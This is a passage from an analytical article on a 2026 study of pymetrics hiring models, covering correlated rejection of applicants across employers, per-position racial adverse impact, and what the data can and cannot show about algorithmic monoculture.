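Most of the excess comes from different models that one vendor built in similar ways, rather than from employers using exactly the same model. The researchers found 142 pairs of employers that shared at least one model, but very few people applied to both employers in a pair. Twelve of the games were the same for every position, and pymetrics reused an applicant's results for 330 days. Someone who played badly one afternoon could therefore take the same results to every employer for most of a year. Creel and Hellman worry about this kind of persistence.

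### How much of the repeated rejection is real

People's own behaviour could inflate these rates. Someone who gets a recommendation, and then a job, will probably stop applying, while someone who keeps failing may try again. The people with many applications would then include unusually many who kept failing, even if every decision were independent. The fictitious applicants in the experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters couldn't stop when they succeeded, which may be one reason their rejections matched the independent rate.

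A simulation in the 2026 study avoids this problem. The researchers chose 1,000 applicants at random and asked pymetrics to score them with 495 of its models, whether or not they had applied for those jobs. Of the 939 applicants with results, none failed every model, and the least successful was recommended by 52.

The researchers then assumed that each person applied only for a random selection of plausible jobs, meaning ones whose models had also assessed people with applications in common. Applicants needed 25 applications to bring their chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. This seems to be the study's best evidence of correlated rejection. It also puts pymetrics between Peng and Garg's two extremes, since extra applications helped, but much less than they would have if the decisions had been independent.

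Employers' rejections can be correlated without their errors being correlated. Ten excellent recruiters, working separately, would all reject a clearly unqualified applicant. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of ability, so they can't say how many of the people rejected everywhere would have done the jobs well.

### Results by race

US regulators look for adverse impact, which occurs when an employer selects one group at less than four fifths of the highest group's rate and the gap is statistically significant. Across all pymetrics data, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. Every group's rate is above the four-fifths threshold, as researchers from pymetrics had reported earlier.

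Averages can hide large differences, because a model that favours a group for one job can offset a model that disfavours it elsewhere. Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately and found the following.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
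| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.7% | 18.5% |
| Extra recommendations if selection rates had been equal there | 11,513 | 29,320 |

These figures include a correction for testing hundreds of positions. Without it, the share of positions with adverse impact on Black applicants would be 17.6%. About 60% of applicants gave no race, so the true number of people affected is probably higher. Adverse impact appeared even though the games collect no names or other obvious signs of race and pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model, which is a warning to employers who rely on a vendor's overall audit.

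Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, says the tools "increase racial bias". The data don't establish an increase, because they don't show how the same employers would have treated the same applicants without pymetrics. As a rough comparison, Kline and colleagues found discrimination against distinctively Black names in 7% of the positions they tested, but they measured it differently. The racial gaps also don't show that sharing a vendor is harmful, since a model used by only one employer could have the same bias.

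### What the data can say about the theorem

To test Kleinberg and Raghavan's result, a researcher would have to compare the value of the people firms hire with and without the shared algorithm. The pymetrics data don't show whom the employers hired or how well those people worked, and they include no comparable market in which the same employers used separate tools. Sarah Bana, a coauthor of the study, says in Smith's *Q&A* (2026) that the paper contains no causal evidence.

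The pymetrics models also differ from general language models in that they are classifiers applied to game results, and they always give the same score for the same play. A language model's score can vary between runs, and applicants can rewrite a résumé for each job, while pymetrics made them wait 330 days to play again. Both differences might make repeated rejection less common with language models. On the other hand, pymetrics trained most of its models on a particular client's employees, whereas many deployers of a language model use it without modifying it, so their rejections could be more alike than those in the study.

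Some research measures the quality of hires. Bommasani and colleagues cite work by Cowgill (2020) and by Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) suggesting that employers can find better or less conventional candidates by following a hiring algorithm's recommendations. This is good evidence that an algorithm can help the firm that uses it, but that is already an assumption of the theorem. In the three-candidate example, a researcher who studied only the second firm to adopt the algorithm would see that firm's gain but miss its rival's larger loss.

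A useful natural experiment would therefore have to follow all the employers that compete for the same workers. Hedden and Raghavan call for studies of markets that move towards or away from monoculture. For example, a vendor might enter some cities before others, or close down and force its clients to choose different tools. Researchers could then compare the later job performance of everyone hired in each city, including people at firms that never used the vendor.

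Employers could supply some of the missing evidence. Bana recommends that they advance a random group of applicants regardless of score and see how those applicants do. If several clients of one vendor did this, they would learn how well the applicants that all their models reject can do the job.
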